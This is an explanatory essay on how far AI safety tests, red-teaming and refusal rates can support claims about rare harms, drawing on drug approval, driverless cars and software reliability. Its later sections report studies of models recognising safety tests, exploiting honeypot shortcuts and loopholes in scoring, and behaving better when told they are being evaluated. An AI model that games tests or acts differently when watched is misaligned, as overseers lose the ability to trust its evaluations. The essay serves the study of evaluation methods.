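Regulators may also use a proxy to rescue a product that has failed to show a real benefit. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and three of the agency's advisers resigned over the decision. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval because the evidence was too weak for full approval. People from industry, patient groups and other organisations told Kaltenboeck and colleagues in interviews that this kind of "salvage" use was one warning sign that a drug would not succeed. It would be a similar warning sign if an AI company began promoting a filter's refusal rate after a trial with real users had gone badly.

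The delays occur partly because a company can earn money from a drug before the trial ends, which gives it little reason to hurry. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial and risk getting the comparison treatment when they can already get the drug from a doctor. The FDA now recommends that companies start confirmatory trials before approval. A 2022 law lets the agency require this and withdraw drugs faster.

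Cancer drugs received full approval nearly two years sooner when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, according to FDA data reported in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. This doesn't prove that an early start saves two years of research, because a trial that starts earlier will usually finish earlier, and the companies that start early may have more money or better drugs.

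### Which AI measures to adopt before they are proven

The example and the record on drugs both suggest adopting an unproven measure when it is cheap, easy to reverse and possible to test while in use. The table applies these criteria to five AI safety measures.

| Measure | Cost if it doesn't work | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Extra filter on a chatbot | Some refused requests, until the company turns it off | Adopt now, but leave it off for some randomly chosen accounts |
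| Warning banner | Low, though it may give false reassurance | Run a short trial first |
| Compulsory incident reports | Staff time | Adopt now, and check later whether regulators use the reports |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Lost knowledge, and possibly the cost of retraining the model | Test on smaller models first |
| Licences for frontier models | Delayed products and abandoned projects | Require stronger evidence, or set an expiry date |

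The extra filter is a good candidate because the company can switch it off within minutes and compare accounts with and without it. A banner is just as easy to remove, but a trial like the one by Ibrahim and colleagues needs only one conversation with each participant, so waiting for the result delays the decision only briefly.

A licensing system is much harder to reverse. Repealing the law won't bring back a research project that closed because it couldn't get a licence. The potential benefit may still justify the risk if the models are dangerous enough. An expiry date would limit the harm from a mistake, although companies would still have spent money on complying.

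Sometimes the safety measure is the reversible option. A company that keeps a model's weights private can publish them later, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it can't recall them once they are public. If the company is unsure whether a model is dangerous, it makes sense to require more evidence for publishing the weights than for holding them back a few months longer. The delay does have a disadvantage, because researchers and smaller companies benefit from open models.

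Accelerated approval is a poor fit for measures against attacks that have never happened. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that the FDA won't consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial of the drug's benefits isn't feasible. A trial can't count how many biological attacks a filter prevents when there would probably have been none during the trial without the filter. A trial with volunteers would be better evidence than a refusal rate, but it would still measure a proxy, so regulators shouldn't treat it as confirmation that the filter prevents attacks.

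Even when researchers can test a measure, someone needs a reason to finish the study. A drug company may have a reason not to, because it could lose sales if its confirmatory trial fails. An AI developer usually pays for its safeguards, so it could save money by dropping one that doesn't work. But if a safeguard is cheap and makes the company look responsible, the developer may prefer not to find out whether it works. Officials may also not want to learn that a law they introduced has failed.

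Governments could make a measure expire on a set date unless a study shows that it works. A useful measure could then lapse because nobody carried out the study. To prevent that, governments should fund the study and secure access to AI companies' data before the measure takes effect.

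## What a clean test result proves when the harm is rare

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it on requests that it should refuse. A clean result, with no harmful replies, is strong evidence of safety if an unsafe model would normally fail several times in a test of that size, but weak evidence if even an unsafe model rarely fails. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 dangerous requests. A test of 520 such requests, the number in the widely used AdvBench collection, would still come back clean 59% of the time. Yet if users sent the model a million dangerous requests a year, it would give about 1,000 harmful replies.

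### The rule of three

A simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean result. If a model fails on a proportion p of requests, it passes any one request with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the model passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

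(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

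For 520 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. A model with a clean result on AdvBench could therefore give up to 5,700 harmful replies per million similar requests. This limit is not a best estimate, and the true rate could be zero. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in 20 would find no failures. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

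### Why driverless cars needed so many miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

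Showing that the cars were better than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars were safe enough.

Ten years later, Waymo has enough miles for a useful comparison. In September 2026, it published results for 271 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports.

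| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

These comparisons are possible because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the reductions are far larger than the 20% in RAND's example. Waymo still has too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would be barely enough to show that Waymo's cars were no worse.

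Nobody randomly assigned these journeys to human or automated drivers. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city but not for the time of day, and it leaves out motorways. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). These differences could explain part of the 95% reduction in serious crashes, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they give less assurance about the newest one.

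Most of this evidence came only after the cars were carrying passengers. AI developers could also learn about common harms after release, but they would need something like the crash reports that Waymo must file with the US road safety regulator.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate but not the probability that a model is unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this by comparing two possibilities. Either the model has an unacceptable harm rate, p_u, or it has a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result if the model is unsafe, divided by the chance if it is acceptable:

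likelihood ratio = (1 − p_u)^n ÷ (1 − p_s)^n

The odds that the model is unsafe after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 requests and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000. The chance of seeing no failures on 520 prompts is 59% for the unsafe model and 77% for the acceptable one, and the ratio of the first to the second is 0.77. Someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that estimate only to 44% after a clean result. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates, always with an acceptable model that fails half as often as the unsafe one.

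| Harm rate if unsafe | Likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% |

A test of this size is therefore quite informative about common harms and almost useless for rare ones. At the 1 in 100 rate, even one failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times. At the 1 in 1,000 rate, one failure would instead raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 61%.

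These figures depend on the choice of alternatives. If the acceptable model never failed, 520 clean prompts would lower a 50% belief in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to 37% instead of 44%. Kaur uses a model that is half as harmful as the alternative because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

If the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one example that testers can reproduce nearly settles it. Even a long clean record is very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that fails very rarely would usually have the same record.

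### How large a test the decision requires

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss when the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 to L. If the odds before the test were O, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O).

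For example, a regulator might consider a wrongful release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and start with even odds. The likelihood ratio must then be 0.01 or lower, so the test has to cut the odds at least a hundredfold. The table shows how many independent prompts must all give clean results to achieve this, to cut the odds tenfold, and to rule out the harm rate with 95% confidence.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Rule out this rate | Cut the odds tenfold | Cut the odds a hundredfold |
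|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If a harm is ten times rarer, testing for it takes about ten times as many prompts. The largest of the eight sets of test prompts Kaur examined had 2,100, enough for only the top row.

Even an acceptable model may be unlikely to get a clean result. A model that fails on average once in 200 requests has only a 1% chance of passing 915 in a row. Developers who expect a few failures should therefore run a larger test and decide in advance how many failures they will allow.

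The starting odds matter as much as the loss ratio. If the regulator initially believes there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, the number of prompts required at the 1 in 1,000 rate falls from 9,204 to about 4,800. At 1%, it falls to 21. A confident developer could justify release with hardly any testing, so Kaur is right to ask companies to publish their starting odds and loss ratio along with the result.

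Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't solve this problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice, and that a cautious upper limit shouldn't be used as an estimate in later calculations. If one model has a clean result on 100 prompts and another on 10,000, their upper limits are about 3% and 0.03%. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the amount of testing and doesn't show that one model is safer.

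The harm rates in the table are also assumptions, because few companies publish usable figures. The rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. A grader who counts borderline replies will record more failures than one who counts only complete instructions for a weapon. Counting a more common event makes the test more informative, just as Waymo can measure its rate of serious crashes before its rate of deaths because serious crashes are more frequent. But borderline replies are then a proxy for the dangerous ones, and a safeguard might reduce only the borderline replies.

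### Showing that a safeguard halved the harm

Ruling out a 1% harm rate in one model with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. Showing that a new safeguard has halved that rate takes many more. On 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate about three times. Chance alone could easily produce or hide that difference.

Kaur calculates that researchers need about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They could then expect about 37 failures without the safeguard and 18 with it. The 3,700 figure assumes a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. To also detect a safeguard that makes things worse, researchers need about 4,700 prompts per version. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the one-sided test needs about 37,000 prompts per version.

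With only the 520 AdvBench prompts, statistical power is 23%, so researchers would miss a real halving of the harm rate more than three-quarters of the time. None of the eight test sets reaches 80% power at a 1% harm rate.

Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because researchers can then look only at those where the results differ. In the best case, where every prompt that defeats the new version also defeats the old one, about 1,350 prompts run through both versions would be enough. The reduction is smaller if the two versions fail on different prompts.

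### When many prompts amount to only a few

All these calculations assume independent prompts, but test designers often write a few templates and produce many variations on each. If a model recognises one request for a bomb recipe, it will probably recognise the next 20 with similar wording.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With 25 prompts per family and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 2%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

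Repeated replies to the same prompt cause a similar problem. In an example Kaur discusses, Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

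Independent prompts can still be unlike the ones people use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If attackers use an approach missing from the test, a clean result sets no upper limit on how often that approach succeeds. Kaur compared two test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the tests had little in common with the messages. However, those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

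### What it means when a red team fails

Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts, because testers adapt to the model's replies. The value of a clean result then depends on how often the red team succeeds against unsafe models (q₁) and against acceptable ones (q₀). The likelihood ratio for one failed attempt is (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Likelihood ratio if the red team fails | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
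|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

In all three rows, the red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but its failure is informative only if it usually fails against acceptable models. A red team might be recorded as succeeding against an acceptable model because its graders count harmless chemistry as dangerous. If a company reports only how often attacks succeed against unsafe models, readers also need the rate for acceptable models to interpret the result.

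An attempt here means a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has made one attempt rather than 100. For another independent attempt, the company needs a different tester, or at least a fresh start that doesn't build on the first.

A positive control measures how often a red team catches an unsafe model. The company gives the testers a model it knows has the fault, ideally without telling them it is faulty, and records whether they find the fault. If they find it in nine out of ten independent campaigns, q₁ is about 90%. The company can estimate q₀ the same way, using a model it has good reason to consider acceptable.

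Ten campaigns give only a rough estimate, since nine successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 56% and q₀ were still 10%, a clean result would lower the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 33%.

The control model must also have a fault like the one the company is worried about. A model without refusal training is easy to break, so finding its faults doesn't show that the testers could find a subtle one. A control can also make the red team look too effective if the real model behaves better when it detects a test. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models suitable as controls but almost never publish how often their tests catch these models' faults.

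Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* links the trust that software engineers can place in a successful test to the chance that a faulty program would reveal its faults during testing. Without an estimate of that chance, it is hard to tell whether a system passed because it is safe or because the test was poor.

### Getting more information from each test

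Kaur calculates that if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a test limited to 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe. This limit applies to tests that record only whether each reply was harmful. Researchers with access to a model's internals can learn more from each reply.

Angell and colleagues first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When they generated one reply per request by picking the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

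Some of these failures may be errors by the automated grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful reply would still appear to fail on about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests the grader was more accurate than that, but researchers who study very rare failures need to check the grader as carefully as the model.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing thousands of replies. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often. They then counted the altered model's harmful replies, weighting each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose one in five of the altered model's replies is harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original model's harm rate is then 1/5 × 1/2,000,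 or one in 10,000.

With this method, the team could estimate harm rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original, or the estimate may miss important harms. Each estimate also covers only one wording of a request.

Another approach is to forecast failures on untested prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, including prompts the model usually refused. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts tends to rise predictably as the set grows. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

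A developer could use such a forecast to fix a weakness before release. The forecast depends on future prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover new types of attack. It is also based on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, which makes it sensitive to chance. Most of the experiments measured the probability of particular words, such as the name of an ingredient, rather than whether the whole reply would help someone cause harm.

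### When testing can't carry the claim

For the most serious harms, even much better tests may not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software for passenger aircraft, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under their assumptions, if someone with no earlier knowledge of a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

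After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone who is already strongly confident in the program can reach the same conclusion with less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that initial belief, which needs its own evidence.

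Littlewood and Strigini examined where that evidence might come from. A good development process helps, but even if a method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, their formula gives only an 11 in 12 chance that the next will be reliable. A mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property, but the proof may contain an error or the design may not match the real world. They concluded that combining these sources supports somewhat stronger claims, but still falls far short of establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

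In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their message remained valid, although faster computers had made much longer tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about whether the test itself was sound had become more important. Littlewood and Strigini also stressed that they had never claimed a fixed limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

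The most useful suggestion for AI is to design the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety had to have separate protection.

An AI developer could similarly put two filters around a model. If each misses one dangerous request in 100 and they fail independently, together they miss one in 10,000. Testing the whole system to show a rate that low would take about 30,000 prompts, while testing each filter separately would take a few hundred. But the filters may not fail independently, because a request that gets past one may also get past the other. If the second filter misses one in five of the requests that get past the first, the combined rate is one in 500. The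 developer should therefore test the second filter on requests that got past the first.

Evidence that doesn't rely on counting failures can also support a claim about rare harm. An uplift trial may show that even a model without safeguards gives novices little help with a dangerous task. Engineers can remove an AI agent's access to the systems it could damage and check that the restriction works. A safety case can combine this evidence with the test results.

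Waymo's record suggests that developers could also release a system gradually and measure harm as use grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended such pilot studies, along with rules that regulators update as evidence arrives. This approach suits harms that are limited and quickly visible, such as minor crashes or faulty refunds by a customer service agent. It doesn't suit harms so severe that society can't accept even one, because the first clear evidence of failure would be the disaster itself.

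## Whether test results hold in real use

With enough test prompts, a developer can measure precisely how often a model refuses harmful requests. But the refusal rate is only a proxy for harm in real use, and improving a proxy doesn't always reduce the harm. In one medical case, drugs that improved a proxy killed patients.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, nobody knew whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs lowered the risk of death, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989), though the treatment seemed sensible.

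Doctors were judging the drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. The researchers chose patients who had responded well by this measure and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients given the drugs.

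Some proxies are more reliable than the one in CAST. Lowering LDL cholesterol, for example, does protect against heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

Philosophers usually cite the case to show that trials are better evidence than a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes Holman's objection that the case is an example of massive bias from drug company sponsorship and doesn't settle which kind of evidence is better. His objection is relevant to AI too, because the companies that sell the models also choose many of the proxies.

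### When a proxy can stand in for harm

Like the surrogate endpoints used to approve drugs, a refusal rate is a good guide to harm only if changing the rate also changes the harm. A careful company with a high refusal rate might have little misuse because it also checks customers' identities and bans abusers. A company that copied only the refusals might see no fall in misuse.

The measure must also have no large effect on harm through routes the proxy doesn't track. The drugs in CAST suppressed the extra beats but harmed patients in some other way, which the researchers had not identified when they published their final results.

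Safeguards can have side effects that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot for help with a scam, and 400 of them go on to defraud someone. A new filter refuses 900 of the requests. If everyone it refused gave up, 40 frauds would remain. But if 600 of the 900 switch to another company's chatbot and succeed as often as before, they add 240 frauds. The filter also blocks some bank employees who are writing fraud warnings, which leads to 50 more frauds. The total is then 330 frauds a month, down from 400, so a filter that refuses 90% of requests has reduced fraud by less than a fifth.

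Researchers could check whether a proxy such as refusal rate predicts harm by comparing several trials that measure both. If the safeguards that raised refusal rates most also reduced harm most, refusal rates would be a useful guide to how well similar safeguards work. Each trial would need to compare people using protected and unprotected models, and hardly any such trials exist.

### What safety scores measure

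It makes sense to check whether refusal tests agree with each other before asking whether refusal rates predict harm. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems and compared how the rest ranked the models. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly ranked the models similarly, but refusal tests often agreed only weakly, and the rankings from some pairs were unrelated or tended to be reversed.

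Refusal tests that agree only weakly with each other could each be sound, because refusal may consist of several separate skills, such as recognising a request for a weapon and recognising a scam. But a company could choose a test on which its model does well and report the result as the model's refusal rate.

The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A higher refusal rate on harmful requests may therefore mean only that a model has become more cautious overall. Developers can check for this by also reporting the refusal rate on harmless requests.

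Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

Some safety tests mainly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each model a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. That is about as high as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A company could train a larger model, score better on such a test and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

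Resistance to jailbreaks, by contrast, correlated negatively with capability (−28% to −43%), so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. These results come from models available in 2024, but Desai and colleagues also found that scores on several kinds of safety test, including ethics and bias, correlate more strongly with capability than with each other.

This problem is worst when someone compares different models. If a developer runs the same model with and without a safeguard, general ability stays nearly the same, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the safeguard. Ren and colleagues give a similar example using the Brier score, which measures how accurate a model's stated probabilities are. It can show whether a technique improves one model's calibration, but across models it mostly tracks how often each model is right.

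Few benchmark designers check whether their tests resemble real use. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the test is meant to measure | 78% |
| Offer evidence that the test measures it | 53% |
| Compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
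| Use statistical tests or report uncertainty | 16% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The shares could be different for safety tests alone, because the review covers benchmarks of all kinds and leaves out those that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues also warn about reusing questions written for another purpose. Exams that ban calculators, for instance, use numbers easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on these exams and still struggle with larger numbers. Test designers who reuse an old list of harmful requests may similarly miss the requests that users make today.

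### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they got a harmful reply. Companies use this rate to claim that a new safeguard works or that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support such claims.

One reason is that testers count success differently. In one re-examined study, one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. But the first method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if its most promising reply was harmful, while the second had only one scored reply. If every try had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The study therefore can't show which method is better. A developer could make the same mistake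 by giving testers many tries against an old safeguard and only a few against its replacement.

Some test requests labeled "harmful" are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that helps with harmless requests like these gets a worse safety score.

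Finally, the grader can make more mistakes on one model than on another. If a share α of replies is truly harmful, the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The table is based on an example from the paper, with the grader's error rates worked out from the other figures.

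| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly harmful | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies the grader flags | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

A grader can be right equally often about two equally safe models and still make one look much worse. This could easily happen when a developer tests a safeguard that changes the style of a model's replies. For example, graders often mistook an older Claude model's harmless way of responding for harm. To catch such errors, people should check a sample of replies from both the protected and unprotected versions.

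### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, had become more common and could cause testers to miss dangerous abilities. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. By December, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

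A model that recognises a test can distort the results by behaving differently. The size of the distortion depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, but in only 1% when it thinks it is being tested.

| Share of test runs the model recognises | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in real use |
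|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

A larger test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Comparing the model with and without a safety measure may not help either. If safety training raised the share of tests the model recognised from 50% to 90%, misbehaviour in the test would fall by about two-thirds even though behaviour in real use stayed the same. Researchers have had to consider this possibility when training models not to scheme (secretly pursue their own aims).

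Researchers can tell a model that it is being tested to see whether knowing this changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a honeypot, a test that tempts the model to cheat by offering an obvious shortcut. The researcher sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour".

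| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

On a larger set of honeypots, the newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a loophole. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to tasks it can recognise as tests.

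That conclusion is tentative, as peralice says. The work took only a couple of days, and the main experiment used a single honeypot and the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. The comparison with ordinary programming rests on one task. Still, the fall from 34% to 7% is large and a good reason not to treat a low cheating rate on honeypots as evidence of honesty elsewhere.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real situations. These were long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better in the tests.

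The models often misunderstood what the test was for. Those that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning had the largest gaps between tests and real use. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the true purpose changed the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

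Both results fit the idea that a model's behaviour depends more on what it thinks a test is meant to measure than on whether it thinks it is being tested. They seem to conflict because a single line about testing had a large effect on Fable 5.2, but that line also included what the benchmark measured, which was a strong hint about the test's purpose. The models and tasks differed, so other explanations are possible.

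The lack of an effect in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment is also hard to interpret. Awareness may not matter, or the agents may already have suspected a test, in which case telling them added little. Researchers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

The direction of the error matters when judging a safety measure. If models behave better in tests than in real use, a safeguard can look effective when it isn't. If they behave worse in tests because they misunderstand the task, a developer may reject a useful safeguard or spend months fixing a problem that hardly ever occurs in real use. Developers can't determine from evaluation awareness alone which way to correct a score.

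### Tests built from real use

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by basing it on what users really do. A developer can take a past conversation, remove personal details, stop it before a risky moment and let a new model continue. For an agent, the developer can recreate the files and tools from a real task. Unrealistic data or tool responses can still reveal the test, as AIAIAI.FYI notes.

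Taking test requests from recent conversations also makes them more realistic. Kaur compared standard test sets with real conversations and found that the two can be very different. A sample of recent use shows which problems are common, so a developer can estimate how many harmful replies a new model would give per million conversations.

The developer can then check the estimate by recording a prediction before release, measuring the same behaviour afterwards and comparing the two. Over many releases, this would show whether the tests predict real behaviour well enough to support decisions. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Their first results show that the check is necessary, since a developer relying on the tests alone would have underestimated the behaviour in all six models.

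Comparing test results with real use can mislead. Researchers have to decide which real situations count as similar to the test, and a poor match could create a gap between the two results or hide one. They also see only the failures their monitoring catches. If monitoring misses half the harmful replies in real use, a test that underestimates the rate of harmful replies by half will look accurate.

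Past conversations are also a poor guide to new kinds of use. A replayed conversation contains the old model's replies, and users might have responded differently to the new model's. People may try more ambitious tasks once a model can do them. Because very serious misuse is rare, an ordinary sample may contain no examples of it. Tests built from real use therefore work best for common problems, such as agents that ignore a warning.

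### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed list of test requests covers only the attacks its designers thought of, so people who look for a weakness will probably succeed more often than the test requests did.

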